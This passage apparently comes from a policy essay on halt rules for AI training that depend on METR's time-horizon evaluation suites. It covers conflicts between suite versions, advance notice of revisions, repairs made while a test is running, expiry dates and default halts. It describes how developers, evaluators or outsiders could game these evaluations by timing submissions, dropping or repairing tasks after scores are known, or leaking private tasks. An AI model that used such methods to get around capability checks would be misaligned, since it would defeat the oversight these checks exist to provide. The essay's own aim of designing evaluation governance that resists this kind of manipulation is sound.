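The rule has to specify what happens when the suites disagree, as they do about GPT-5. If either suite can trigger a halt, OpenAI stops in January, and any fault that inflates scores on either suite can stop a company. If a halt requires both, OpenAI continues, and a fault that lowers scores on either suite can prevent a halt for a dangerous model.

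Bremer discusses a related way to handle outdated standards, the equivalency determination, in which an agency accepts something other than the version a regulation cites. A developer would ask for this only when its model scored lower on the newer suite. In practice, a developer would then have to stop only if its model crossed the threshold on both suites.

Running both suites takes about 24% more runs than running TH1.1 alone. METR runs each task six times, so the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take 1,368 runs. METR removed 15 of the old tasks and redefined 40, and running the original versions of those 55 adds 330 runs. The remaining old tasks are either unchanged or have only a new human completion time, so the same runs can count for both suites. But METR has limited capacity and already skips some models, so the extra runs could mean that it tests fewer of them.

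### Advance notice and tests in progress

A halt rule could require the reviser to publish a new suite's effect on past models' results before adopting it. METR published such a comparison in January 2026, but on the same day as the new suite. A month's notice would have let anyone ask why GPT-5's result rose so much more than Opus 4.5's, and perhaps find a faulty task.

The drawback is that everybody would also know whom the change would hurt. OpenAI would have had a month to fight the revision, or to finish a training run before the revised rule applied. The reviser could also drop tasks until the result suited a favoured company. One remedy is for the reviser to commit to the tasks and scoring before anyone runs the models. After an outside auditor published the results, the reviser would have to adopt or reject the whole suite, changing it only to correct proven errors. Brundage and colleagues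 want something similar for audits, with companies given a formal chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions.

Another limit would forbid revision while a model is being tested. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that change themselves. Whoever approves an update must set the smallest worthwhile improvement and the largest tolerable loss of other abilities before the evaluation begins. Otherwise they could adjust the standard to fit the result.

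With many developers, however, somebody is almost always testing a model. METR added new results on ten dates between August 2025 and May 2026, so a ban on revision during any test would nearly freeze the suite. Judging each model by the version in force when its test starts is more practical, although developers can then time their submissions. A model submitted on 28 January 2026 would have faced TH1, but two days later it would have faced TH1.1.

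Even this version of the limit needs an exception for repairs. METR says it often has to restart runs because its software breaks or the tasks need fixing. If evaluators had to leave broken tasks alone, models would fail them for the wrong reason and the halt could come late. But an evaluator who may repair tasks after seeing a score can also change the score, so the rule should require evaluators to log each repair and rerun the affected tasks for every model still under test.

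### Expiry dates and default halts

An expiry date forces somebody to reconsider a suite that might otherwise become outdated unnoticed, but the date is hard to choose. With a one-year limit, TH1 would have lasted until March 2026, some weeks after METR replaced it. TH1.1 would have lasted until January 2027, although METR warned in May 2026 that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

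That warning wouldn't have mattered much to the 180-minute rule, because a model with a 16-hour horizon exceeds the threshold by any reasonable estimate. Retiring the suite as soon as the best models outgrew it would have discarded a test that still worked near the threshold. Drafters could instead require a minimum number of sound, unleaked tasks that take between 90 minutes and six hours, and let the suite expire when fewer remain. Whoever decides which tasks are sound can then delay or hasten expiry by changing that judgement.

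The rule also needs to cover the period after a suite expires without a replacement. Esposito and Zhang warn that a system approved on a saturated or strategically designed suite may pose different risks than its score suggests, which is a reason not to let training continue on the basis of old results. Halting by default prevents that and gives companies a strong motive to help build the next suite. Magic's promise to stop if it had no danger tests created a similar motive, but only for Magic.

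A default halt across a whole industry, though, could stop companies because the evaluator is busy. METR's results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons. If the rule treated an untested model as one without a valid test, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI would all have had to wait for a non-profit that needs at least one or two weeks per model. Drafters could allow a fixed period for testing and make companies pay for more evaluators, without letting companies choose their own.

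A default halt also gives some people a reason to ruin the test. Someone who wanted to stop all training could leak the private tasks, and a company that had fallen behind might welcome a halt that kept its rivals from pulling further ahead. A secret reserve suite would make this less tempting, but evaluators would have to keep adding harder tasks to it even if nobody ever used it.

Anyone with the power to declare a suite invalid can stop the industry even if no model has reached 180 minutes. It would be risky to give that power to METR, which would also write the replacement, or to a developer, which could use it to slow down competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. Such a body could also rule on whether a suite was still valid. It would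 need to publish its reasons and rule by a short deadline, since companies would not know whether they had to stop until it ruled.
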